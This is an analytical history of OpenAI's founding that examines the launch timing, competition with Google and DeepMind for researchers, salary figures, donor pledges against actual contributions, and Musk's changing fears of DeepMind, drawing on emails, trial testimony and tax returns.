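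The use of YC Org eventually mattered in court. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue over the money he had donated because he had never given OpenAI any cash. It said he had given the money to Y Combinator's nonprofit and to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors can recommend grants but not control them, and that those bodies had then made their own gifts to OpenAI. The argument didn't stop the charitable-trust claim from going to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

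### What set the date

DeepMind's research does not explain well why OpenAI launched in December. Someone who feared DeepMind would build AGI within a few years had good reason to start a rival in 2015 instead of 2018, but little reason to announce it on 11 December instead of in March. AlphaGo's victory was still secret, and the founders gave no estimate of when DeepMind might succeed in their published letters from that autumn.

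According to OpenAI's counterclaims, the discussion at the summer dinner was about whether a new lab could become competitive with DeepMind and stay so. Brockman didn't mention DeepMind when he described the dinner in his blog post. The guests may well have talked about it, but OpenAI wrote its version during a lawsuit in which competition with Google helped to justify its need for capital. In any case, the rivalry would explain why they wanted a lab, but not why they launched it that week.

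The announcement date fits better with NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, which was under way in Montreal. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported that almost 4,000 people attended, nearly twice as many as the year before. Because only 400 papers were accepted, she concluded that most people had come to learn and socialise. The conference's announcements included two new AI start-ups. It was a good week to tell researchers about a new lab, but it also let rival employers talk to them in person. The founders do not give the conference as the reason for the date in any of their published emails.

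There is more direct evidence that the founders hurried because of hiring. On 8 December, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The founders had made offers to people with well-paid alternatives, and delay gave other employers more time to outbid them. Sutskever, whom they wanted as research director, did not give his final answer until launch day. Altman was then expecting DeepMind to make counteroffers the next day.

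The founders therefore probably chose the date because of hiring, and the conference made that week more convenient and more urgent. DeepMind still mattered, but as a rival employer. Facebook could have put the same pressure on the founders, and they would have faced it even if they had never worried about an AGI dictatorship.

Brockman's remarks to the press sometimes reveal less about OpenAI's founding than they seem to. He was talking about scientific breakthroughs when he said "you can't rush it" in Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*. The article also dates the lab's move from theory to reality to "this past January". January 2016 fits the records better than January 2015, because OpenAI adopted its bylaws and received its first assets in January 2016. January 2015 was months before Altman's email to Musk and is hard to reconcile with Brockman's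 own account.

### Would more time have helped?

A few more weeks would have helped the founders most with separating OpenAI from Y Combinator. They changed that part of the plan 21 days before the launch, after making offers under the old plan. If they had waited until spring to launch, they could have first applied for the tax exemption, adopted bylaws and found the lab its own address. But given how slowly they dealt with the paperwork afterwards, they might not have used the time.

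The founders had examined the choice of a nonprofit more than any other. Altman proposed a nonprofit in May, the dinner guests discussed the idea that summer, and Musk suggested an alternative in November. The choice was important and hard to undo, because the certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to charitable purposes.

Musk began to doubt the nonprofit structure within about a year. In December 2016, he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink that a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", partly because there was less sense of urgency. Seven months later, according to a message from Brockman that OpenAI published, Musk said a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be. OpenAI's explanation is that it learned in early 2017, from its work on the competitive video game Dota, that it would need billions of dollars for computing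 power. If the founders learned this only in 2017, a longer discussion in 2015 probably wouldn't have changed their choice.

They could still have agreed on how OpenAI's legal form might change later, including who would have to consent and what the charity would keep. They had good reason to, since Musk had suggested a company only weeks before the launch. Without such an agreement, the question came up again in the dispute of 2017, the new subsidiary of 2019 and the restructuring of 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the change, counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they agreed not to object.

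Control of the lab was the most dangerous question to leave open. The directors were also the members, and the bylaws let members remove a director without giving a reason, so on a board of three, each co-chair's position depended on the goodwill of the other two. Adding the two outsiders in Altman's plan could have made this safer, and the founders had all of 2016 to find them.

But more discussion in 2015 probably would not have prevented the fight of 2017, which was over shares and board seats in a proposed company. A firm rule that no one person could ever control the lab might have prevented it, but it might also have driven Musk away before the launch. The founders therefore had a reason besides lack of time to put off the question of control.

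The founders seem to have left openness vague on purpose. In June 2015, Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, and the words "when applicable" in the certificate left the question undecided. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Brockman later told Tech Brew that the "canonical moment" in their change of mind was the decision not to open-source GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Sutskever had understood the problem three years earlier, so the founders didn't need to delay the launch to discover it. They could have been franker about it in public, but that might have made hiring harder.

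A lawyer could have drafted Altman's safety rule in perhaps an afternoon. The founders adopted the bylaws after the launch, so they could still have included it after the announcement. A related rule appeared almost ten years later in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). Under that agreement, the new company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The rule Altman described to Musk would also have guaranteed that the decision reached the directors before a release.

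## Recruiting and pay in competition with Google

Hiring probably determined when OpenAI launched, and it may also explain why the founders chose a nonprofit that would work for humanity and share its research. By late 2015 they had a rich backer and a goal, but most of the people who could do the research already had well-paid jobs. The founders couldn't outbid Google or Facebook for all of them, so they needed to offer something those companies didn't, and a nonprofit of this kind was a good offer. If hiring does explain the choice, the founders would have needed much the same structure even if they had thought Google harmless, and the shortage of researchers shaped OpenAI more than fear did.

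The drafts of the announcement fit this argument well. Musk told Altman on 8 December that the point of the release was to attract top talent, and added, "Not sure Greg totally gets that." This was unfair to Brockman, who had written about two weeks earlier that the announcement should appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk had replied by asking for a version aimed more at the general public and a longer one for recruits.

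Musk's draft ended by admitting the outcome was uncertain and the pay "low compared to what others will offer". He hoped the goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field". Altman rewrote the middle of the passage, which dealt with the concentration of AI, but kept these sentences word for word. Both men presented the nonprofit structure as a reason to accept lower pay.

### Why so few people mattered

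In his first email to Musk, Altman had about fifty potential recruits in mind. Much of the recent progress in AI had come from deep learning, in which researchers train many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. Few people had much experience with it because it had only recently begun to work well. In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, including Sutskever, published a paper on a network that recognised everyday objects with an accuracy that surprised other scientists.

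Companies soon began bidding for the three men. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, which gave Hinton the idea of an auction. DeepMind quickly dropped out and Microsoft dropped out twice. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

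Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he decided he had to sell as the big companies began competing for researchers. That competition had already helped put DeepMind in Google's hands, which Musk had tried to prevent.

Good programmers couldn't easily take the place of machine-learning experts. Brockman, one of the most admired engineers in Silicon Valley, later wrote that he spent his first three years at OpenAI dreaming of becoming a machine-learning expert and making little progress. He then became one in nine months and concluded that the main obstacle had been mental. A new lab could train people like him, but it needed some experts from the start.

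The wider field was much larger than fifty people. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported an estimate by the Canadian lab Element AI that 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research, about twice as many as a year earlier. But the most famous researchers were valuable for more than their own work, because others wanted to join them. "You are hiring everyone they attract," Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz.

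Google employed many of these stars. In February 2016, Brockman named the two top scientists OpenAI hadn't yet hired: Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, who had invented a technique for generating realistic images, and Alex Graves of DeepMind. Brockman considered Graves a "DeepMind loyalist" and was already interviewing Goodfellow.

### The recruitment of Sutskever

Brockman did most of the early recruiting. In *Greg*, a blog post praising him, Altman wrote that "OpenAI wouldn't have happened without Greg" and described how he researched candidates' backgrounds and followed up persistently. Each candidate had a reason to wait and see who else was joining, which seems to be what Brockman meant when he spoke of a "symmetry problem" in an interview. According to a machine-made summary on Summify, he tackled it by taking his chosen researchers to Napa, in California's wine country, before making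 any official offers.

Brockman wasn't an AI researcher, and he wrote that the group was missing "a core ingredient", an "AI technical visionary". Sutskever could fill that role. He had worked with Hinton and, at Google, had helped develop a widely used method for turning one sequence, such as a sentence, into another. He was also one of the AlphaGo paper's many co-authors, so he probably knew more about DeepMind's progress than the other founders. Their published emails from 2015 don't show whether that progress worried him.

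By 22 November, Altman already had a board seat in mind for Sutskever. Brockman told Musk that day that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names for the lab. So Sutskever was behaving like a founder, but he hadn't finally agreed to leave Google.

Google tried hard to keep Sutskever. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he had declined $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that covered the trial, described this as an offer to work for DeepMind. Both reports may be right, since Google owned DeepMind, but Sutskever worked at Google Brain and Google more likely wanted him to stay there. In February 2016, when Brockman was trying to hire Goodfellow from Google Brain, he worried in a letter that Google would start "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". The letter,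 written within three months of OpenAI's launch and before any litigation, gives no figures but confirms that Google made Sutskever a large offer.

In an interview quoted by Business Today (2025), Musk described the contest for Sutskever as mostly between Hassabis and himself, and said Sutskever "went back and forth" between staying at Google and leaving. He testified at the trial that Google's founders, Page and Sergey Brin, had repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Hassabis, Page and Brin may all have tried to keep him. Musk also told the court that he had "recruited the key people", which is hard to reconcile with Altman's praise of Brockman. Musk may still have been decisive in recruiting Sutskever, and he says the hire ended his friendship with Page.

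None of the founders' published emails mentions delaying the launch for Sutskever. The founders may have delayed it earlier, but on the morning of the announcement Musk still didn't know whether Sutskever would join.

### 11 December, hour by hour

The emails appear to use Pacific time, in which case the day went like this:

- 11:30 a.m.: Altman tells Musk he has just heard that DeepMind will make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He writes that DeepMind has been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the conference in Montreal, and asks whether Musk objects to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.
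- Before 12:15 p.m.: Musk asks whether Sutskever has "come back with a solid yes". He offers to phone anyone who seems uncertain and calls this his "absolute top priority 24/7".
- 12:15 p.m.: Altman replies that Sutskever is committed and "just gave his word".
- 12:35 p.m.: Altman reports that everyone feels great and that the news will go out at 1:30.
- 1:30 p.m.: The planned time of the announcement, in which OpenAI names Sutskever as its research director.
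- 4:41 p.m.: Musk writes to congratulate the staff.

About 75 minutes before the planned announcement, Sutskever committed to joining OpenAI. If he had refused, the founders would have had to find another research director or rewrite the announcement in that time. They might have postponed it, but they didn't discuss this in these emails.

Altman's warning about DeepMind was second-hand, and he didn't tell Musk his source. The idea that DeepMind wanted to kill OpenAI was also a guess, since a company that simply wanted the same researchers would have made them offers too. The emails don't confirm that the counteroffers arrived the next day.

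Press coverage has made Musk's reaction seem fiercer than it was. Business Insider's *Sam Altman once told Elon Musk he worried Google Deepmind was trying* (2024) followed Altman's warning with Musk's remark that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind", as if it were his reply, but Musk wrote it ten weeks later in a discussion of pay. In his published replies on launch day, he asked about Sutskever and didn't mention DeepMind or answer Altman's question about raises.

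The founders first offered salaries of $175,000 a year. Although Altman had told Musk he thought everyone was "motivated by the mission", the founders raised the salaries by $100,000, or 57%, the day after the launch. They also asked each member of the founding team for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

Musk's letter to eight of the staff, copied to Altman, was mostly about hiring. He wrote that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but had right on their side. He called recruitment "our most important consideration" and asked them to think hard about who should join. He particularly recommended brilliant people who hadn't finished their degrees, because it was better to hire them "before they achieve a breakthrough". This was sensible advice, since Google was less likely to be bidding for them yet.

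### What the recruits gave up

On 21 February 2016, Brockman asked Musk for guidance on pay for the first full-time hires since the launch. His letter included pay figures for rival employers. He had presumably heard most of them from the candidates, who had some reason to quote high figures.

| Person or group | Employer | Yearly pay in Brockman's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team, first offers | OpenAI | $175,000 salary |
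| Founding team, after the raise | OpenAI | $275,000 salary, plus Y Combinator stock |
| New hires | OpenAI | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 in total |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook AI Research (spoken offer) | About $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (current pay) | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google (current pay) | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |

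The bonus for new hires depended on performance, so they might get none of it or much more than $125,000. They could also take it as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Nobody could sell the Y Combinator stock for eight years, so Brockman took 20% off its expected value for each year of waiting. That left about 17% after eight years, so stock he expected to be worth $750,000 counted as a bonus of about $125,000, though he remarked that the larger number "sounds a lot more impressive".

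Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. He earned $800,000 a year at Facebook. On the terms for new hires, he would have earned $300,000 with the standard bonus, a cut of 62.5%, or $175,000 without it, a cut of 78%. The comparison isn't exact, because much of his Facebook pay was stock that he would receive gradually, and he might not have kept earning that much if he had stayed.

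Schulman appears to have given up much less. After the December raise, the founding team's salary of $275,000 was higher than the total DeepMind had offered him, although he thought he could easily have got $300,000. Facebook offered Zaremba five times as much as DeepMind offered Schulman. DeepMind may have made bigger offers that Brockman didn't list, but judging by his figures, the highest offers OpenAI had to compete with came from Facebook and the rest of Google.

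OpenAI also paid its top researchers far more than its standard salaries. According to Metz, its tax filing shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, including any signing bonus. That was roughly a third of the $6 million Sutskever says he refused. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reported a $1.9 million salary plus a "hefty starting bonus", which probably counts the bonus twice.

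Goodfellow doesn't seem to have taken a pay cut in his first year. Brockman planned to give him the founding team's terms, and Musk replied to the February letter with "Let's go higher." Goodfellow made $765,000 a year at Google, and OpenAI paid him more than $800,000 in 2016 even though he started only in March. Google may have offered him more to stay. Sutskever, Goodfellow and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel together received over $3.1 million from OpenAI that year. OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits for its 52 employees.

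### Did they come for the mission?

Someone who turns down $6 million for $1.9 million must value something else about the new job very highly. It could be the mission, but it could also be the colleagues, the freedom to choose research projects or the chance to be a founder. Brockman wrote in his letter that Apple was offering researchers $550,000 in cash, probably with stock as well, but "I don't think anyone good is saying yes." OpenAI's mission can't be the only reason good researchers were turning Apple down.

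Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the lower pay that people accept in a more attractive job. An employer with an inspiring purpose can hire people for less, so it has a reason to advertise that purpose whether or not it believes in it. Musk and Altman were advertising OpenAI's purpose when they wrote that the goal and the structure might matter more than pay, though they could also have been sincere. Sutskever acknowledged in January 2016 that sharing research helped with recruitment.

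The researchers mostly talked about the mission. Sutskever told Metz in 2018 that he and others had turned down offers worth several times what they accepted. He expected OpenAI's pay to rise as it pursued its "mission of ensuring powerful AI benefits all of humanity". As a senior figure at OpenAI discussing his own salary, he was unlikely to give a less noble reason. At the trial he again put the mission first, testifying that it was "larger than the structure", according to Wang.

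Brockman gave a more detailed account of his own reasons, writing that safe human-level AI was the one problem he could imagine happily working on for the rest of his life. When he asked Altman in June 2015 what the planned lab was for, Altman answered, "To build safe human-level AI", and Brockman decided on the spot that Altman was the right partner. He admired the "audacity" of the goal. He didn't mention Google, and he had already been planning to start an AI company within a year.

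The clearest moral criticism of DeepMind attributed to the recruits is in Altman's launch-day emails to Musk. He wrote that people were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. But he didn't name anyone, and he was passing on good news to an anxious donor.

Two candidates in Brockman's letter show that the mission's appeal had limits. Tulloch stayed at Facebook, and according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Brockman later said the reason was money. Tulloch worked at OpenAI years later, so he probably hadn't objected to the lab itself. Goodfellow had told Brockman he wasn't mainly concerned with money, though he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the San Francisco Bay Area. He probably hadn't joined OpenAI mainly to stop Google from controlling AGI, since he returned to Google after only 11 months.

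### Was hiring a separate motive?

Deep-learning experts were scarce in 2015, and rich companies were bidding for them. This helps explain why the founders hurried in December and why they advertised the lab's structure so prominently. The shortage can't explain why they wanted a lab in the first place, since building one would have been easier without it.

Competition for researchers is a less convincing explanation of the nonprofit itself. In his May email, Altman paired the nonprofit with "startup-like compensation" rather than asking researchers to accept low pay for a good cause. The founders later found that the nonprofit helped them recruit, but Altman hadn't proposed it for that reason.

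Even if none of the founders had feared Google, Brockman would probably still have looked for AI researchers, since he wanted to start a company, and many of the people who joined him gave no sign that this fear had motivated them. Musk, however, wanted the best people so that OpenAI wouldn't lose to DeepMind, and in his reply to Brockman's pay letter he wrote of the stress DeepMind was causing him. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google because it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". He saw Google's hold on the best researchers as part of the danger, and hiring Sutskever away was a direct way to reduce it.

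## Who promised money and who paid

The search for backers arguably shaped OpenAI as much as fear of Google did. The lab needed money for salaries, and its three best-paid researchers alone cost it more than $3 million in 2016. In June 2015, Altman proposed four people to govern the lab with him, all of them billionaires. In November, according to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk said he wanted a larger part in the project as long as it didn't operate under Y Combinator, and the other founders agreed. They had already made job offers under the old plan, but they changed it to suit Musk, who would fund the lab.

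The other founders also had a reason to share Musk's fears, or to appear to. That reason lasted well beyond Altman's first pitch, because Musk gave money quarter by quarter and could stop whenever he liked. Telling him that DeepMind was harmless would have meant arguing against one of his main reasons for paying. His colleagues may still have sincerely agreed with him about DeepMind in later letters.

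On 21 November 2015, Sutskever worried about Musk's funding in a text exchange with Brockman that later became a trial exhibit: "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it". The second "it" apparently meant Musk's influence over the lab.

### The search for donors

Altman asked Musk for money in October 2015, in the exchange that became Exhibit 7. According to The Verge's summary, he suggested starting with a $100 million commitment by Musk and asked whether Musk could donate an additional $30 million over five years. Altman more likely meant a $100 million fund, with $30 million of it from Musk, than the literal reading of $130 million from Musk alone. OpenAI says that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Brockman's draft announcement in November gave the same figure for the whole lab.

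He was courting other donors too. Bill Gates hadn't committed, but Altman hoped to "have him locked down next week". Altman thought Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook probably wouldn't contribute because Facebook had its own AI lab, FAIR. Neither man was among the donors announced in December, but Amazon's cloud-computing business and the Indian technology firm Infosys were.

Someone who feared any large company controlling AI would have had little reason to want money from the head of Facebook. A person might have wanted it if they feared Google in particular, since Google's rivals were natural allies, or if they needed $100 million and couldn't be selective about donors.

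Musk replied that governance was critical and asked to discuss it. His investment in DeepMind hadn't enabled him to stop Google from buying it, so he may have learned that funding a lab doesn't give an investor a say in who ends up owning it.

### From $100 million to $1 billion

When Musk saw the $100 million figure on 22 November, he told Brockman and Altman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment instead. He assured them that the commitment was real and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

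He was worried about sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he didn't say what the lab would do with the other $900 million. On the standard terms OpenAI offered new staff a few months later, a hundred researchers would have cost $30 million a year, so $1 billion would have paid them for more than thirty years. The founders wrote in the launch announcement that donors had committed $1 billion, but that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The figure made more sense as a way to reassure recruits who might have worried that the lab would run out of money.

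Accounts differ on who promised the $1 billion. The announcement attributed it to all the donors together, as did OpenAI in its 2025 motion. But in its counterclaims six months before that motion, OpenAI had alleged that Musk himself pledged $1 billion, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) also described it as his commitment. Musk's email supports an account between these two, because he had offered a guarantee under which each dollar from another donor reduced what he owed. At trial he conceded that he had offered to commit up to $1 billion, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

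Neither the email nor the announcement set a deadline, so the donors could pay slowly without breaking their promises, and OpenAI couldn't plan around the money.

### The first year's money

Musk was still encouraging the others to spend freely in February 2016, telling them in a letter on the 19th to "do whatever it takes" to bring in the best people. He wanted the lab to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented people elsewhere would take notice. The letters OpenAI published from that month discuss the cost of hiring individual researchers but include no budget for the year or limit on total spending.

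The money came slowly. Musk's first quarterly contribution was late, and OpenAI still depended on YC Org to receive donations. When OpenAI applied for its own tax exemption in September, its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The loan seems to have been a stopgap, since OpenAI's total debts were less than $93,000 at the end of December. Presumably OpenAI had repaid Altman by then, or he had forgiven the debt.

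The Musk Foundation gave YC Org $10 million in 2016, and YC Org passed the same amount on to OpenAI. That was nearly three-quarters of the $13.8 million OpenAI received in contributions that year.

### What arrived

The table's figures come from OpenAI's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects. The last column compares total contributions up to that point with the $1 billion.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Share of $1 billion received so far |
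|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | 1.4% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 4.7% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 9.7% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 13.1% |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | 13.3% |

Donors gave about $133 million in five years, or 13% of the amount announced. They may not have refused to pay the rest, since OpenAI opened its subsidiary to investors in 2019 and had less need to ask for gifts after that. The nonprofit's spending fell sharply the same year, probably because the subsidiary took over most of the work.

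The original plan for $100 million was much closer to what OpenAI received. Contributions had reached $96.9 million by the end of 2018.

At the end of 2017, OpenAI had $7.1 million after subtracting its debts, enough for about three months at that year's rate of spending. A $5 million gift from Musk covered about two months. When he withheld his payments during the 2017 dispute, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime.

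Brockman also never donated the $100,000 he had promised, according to *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI*. In an email asking Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, for money, he had named Musk, Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel as donors and written, "I'm personally donating $100,000." The launch announcement had also named him as a donor.

### How much Musk gave

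Estimates of Musk's own contribution have ranged from about $100 million to nothing:

- **About $100 million.** Musk gave this figure in a tweet in March 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. When OpenAI's lawyer raised the tweet at trial, his earlier deposition indicated that the number was a mistake, according to Robertson (2026). Musk replied that $38 million was still a lot of money.
- **Under $45 million.** OpenAI published this in March 2024, along with a figure of more than $90 million from everyone else.
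- **$38 million.** Musk gave this figure under cross-examination, "in strict monetary terms".
- **Nothing.** OpenAI's lawyers argued this in 2025, on the ground that other charities had owned the money before it reached OpenAI.

The middle two figures are compatible, since $38 million is less than $45 million. If Musk gave $38 million of the $133 million, the others gave about $95 million, which also fits OpenAI's account. The claim that he gave nothing conflicts with Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (published by FindLaw), which begins by referring to "large, charitable donations that Musk made to OpenAI".

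The $38 million probably includes rent. Musk testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year for the main office building, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. About five quarterly gifts would fit between mid-2016 and the pause in August 2017, for a total of $25 million. Fifty months of rent at $250,000 a month would add $12.5 million, making $37.5 million in 55 payments. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, showed the jury a summary of about 60 donations, according to Robertson's post in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). This estimate is only a reconstruction, but it is close to both the number of donations and their total.

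If it is right, Musk's share of the lab's funding is harder to calculate exactly. American charities leave free use of a building out of the contributions on their tax returns, so the $133 million may not include any rent that he or his foundation paid directly to the landlord. Any such rent would raise the total, so his share was at most about 29%. Legal Reader reported his claim that the $38 million was about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, which would make that funding about $63 million. OpenAI's total contributions passed that amount during 2018, so the percentage is plausible only for roughly the first two and a half years.

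Musk paid about 4% of what his guarantee left him responsible for, which was about $910 million after the other donors gave about $90 million. But if Altman's request in October 2015 was for $30 million over five years, Musk gave about a quarter more than Altman first asked for.

### Rent, cars and computers

Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent long after he stopped his quarterly gifts. He left the board in February 2018 but paid the rent until 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Neuralink used part of the building, so the payments weren't purely a gift to OpenAI. Still, someone trying to cut off the lab's money would have stopped paying the rent first, since a move would have disrupted its work.

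Musk also gave four Tesla cars to OpenAI's leading staff in 2017. Both sides in the lawsuit had agreed in writing that the cars were donations to OpenAI, but Musk testified that he had bought them at full price and given them to individuals as a reward. He offered them in July, a few weeks before he began demanding control of the proposed company.

OpenAI also needed computers. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whether the lab could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer. Huang promised the lab one of the first units and delivered it himself. Musk had described OpenAI to him as a nonprofit "funded by me and a few others".

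Microsoft made a bigger offer. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years for computing time with a list price of $60 million. The $50 million discount from the list price exceeded all the contributions OpenAI received in 2016 and 2017 combined. In return, OpenAI would test Microsoft's software tools, help promote its cloud service and appear in joint publicity. If OpenAI used less than $10 million of computing, it would have to pay Microsoft the difference.

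Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous". He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time and say so publicly, but he didn't want to sign a contract or have to promote its products. Microsoft then dropped the promotion requirement, and Musk accepted as long as it didn't use the deal in active messaging.

Musk objected to looking like part of Microsoft's marketing, not to depending on a technology giant for computers. The founders had started OpenAI partly to keep AI out of one large company's hands, and within a year they were relying on another large company. They could defend this if the danger was Google, because Microsoft was well behind Google in AI. It is harder to reconcile with the broader wish, in Musk's draft of the announcement, that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated".

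### Money as a limit

The founders needed money because they wanted a lab, so the need for money doesn't explain why they wanted one. A charity was also a poor choice if their main aim was to raise a lot of money. The nonprofit took five years to collect $133 million. In July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could pay investors, Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The founders knew they could set up an ordinary company instead, because Musk had suggested one in November 2015.

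OpenAI's tax returns show that it paid Altman nothing in 2016, 2017 or 2018, so he doesn't seem to have been after a salary either. He may have hoped for influence or for wealth later on, but the returns can't show whether he did.

Money limited what kind of lab the founders could have and whom they had to please. How much they needed Musk depends on what other donors would have done without him. He told the jury that OpenAI "would not exist" without him, and the 2016 figures partly support this, since without the $10 million from his foundation the lab would have had less than $4 million in contributions. But Altman was able to lend OpenAI $10 million that year. He could probably also have approached two of the donors in Brockman's email to Mayer without Musk's help, since Livingston had co-founded Y Combinator and Thiel was a part-time partner there.

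Over five years, donors other than Musk gave nearly all of the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise. Their gifts make it plausible that Altman could have opened a smaller lab without Musk, though some of them may have given because Musk's name and guarantee made the lab look safe to fund. The smaller lab would probably have stayed inside Y Combinator, as Altman had intended, and its founders could not have announced $1 billion.

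## Fear of Google and the fight for control, 2016 to 2018

It is hard to tell from the founders' 2015 letters whether they feared Google or simply wanted to run an AI lab, since either motive could have led them to start OpenAI. In 2017 they concluded that they needed billions of dollars to keep up with Google, and each had to decide how much control, money or independence to give up to get it. Those choices are some evidence of what had mattered to them from the start.

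They are better evidence about 2017 than about 2015, though. By 2017 the founders thought AGI might be only a few years away, and a share in OpenAI looked much more valuable, so someone who had started the lab out of fear could have later come to want it for himself.

### Musk's letters about DeepMind

In a letter of 19 February 2016, ten weeks after the launch, Musk guessed that the probability of DeepMind creating a "deep mind", by which he apparently meant AGI, would pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so his real estimate may have been lower. Sutskever, who knew much more about the research, replied the same morning without commenting on DeepMind's chances. He said that nobody could build AI yet because they lacked key ideas. OpenAI later published Musk's letter.

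Three days later, in his reply to Brockman's letter about pay, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He added that DeepMind, which had announced AlphaGo's victory the month before, was obviously making major progress. This is the most vivid statement of his fear in the letters, but he wrote it after OpenAI's founding and the AlphaGo news, so it can't show how afraid he was in 2015.

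In April 2016, Musk gave his chief of staff a comment evidently meant for The New York Times. He wrote that they had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". This principle applied to Musk as well as to Google.

By December 2016, Musk was worried that OpenAI was losing to Google. He told colleagues at Neuralink that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He blamed the nonprofit structure for a weaker sense of urgency and was willing to reconsider it, although the founders had presented it a year earlier as what set them apart from companies like Google.

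Musk issued his next warnings after the 2017 negotiation failed. On 31 January 2018, after the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy sent him figures on conference papers, he told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Without dramatic action, he wrote, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The next day he told Brockman and Sutskever that only Tesla could hope to compete, and that even its chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

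Shivon Zilis was even more alarmed. She worked for Musk on AI at Tesla, Neuralink and OpenAI, acted as his go-between with OpenAI's other founders, and later had children with him. In a text exchange from February 2018, included in The Verge's list of exhibits, she told Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She thought it would be irresponsible not to find a way to do so, and that Musk underestimated his own influence over Hassabis. Musk replied, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way."

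On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance, "Not 1%", of being relevant to DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically. He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately and that humanity's future was, unfortunately, in Hassabis's hands. Altman answered that OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the money but wasn't executing quickly enough. Musk told Altman that he was underestimating his competitors and should always overestimate them, a rule Musk had also given in 2016. Someone who follows that rule will give frightening estimates whatever the evidence, so neither the 10% nor the 0% reliably shows what Musk believed.

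### Was the fear stronger after the founding?

Musk certainly expressed his fear of DeepMind more strongly after OpenAI's launch. In the published letters from before the launch, his one clear attack on DeepMind came in a discussion of names for the lab. Some of the difference may be because the lawyers had more reason to publish letters from the years in dispute. Musk had also shown his worry before 2015, when he tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind.

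AlphaGo gave Musk a good reason to become more afraid, but he also had a new reason to care about DeepMind, because he was now publicly associated with a competing lab. His language changed accordingly. In Vance's biography he had worried that Page might produce something evil by accident, and in 2018 he worried that OpenAI would be irrelevant. The founder of any struggling start-up might have written much the same in 2018 about its biggest rival.

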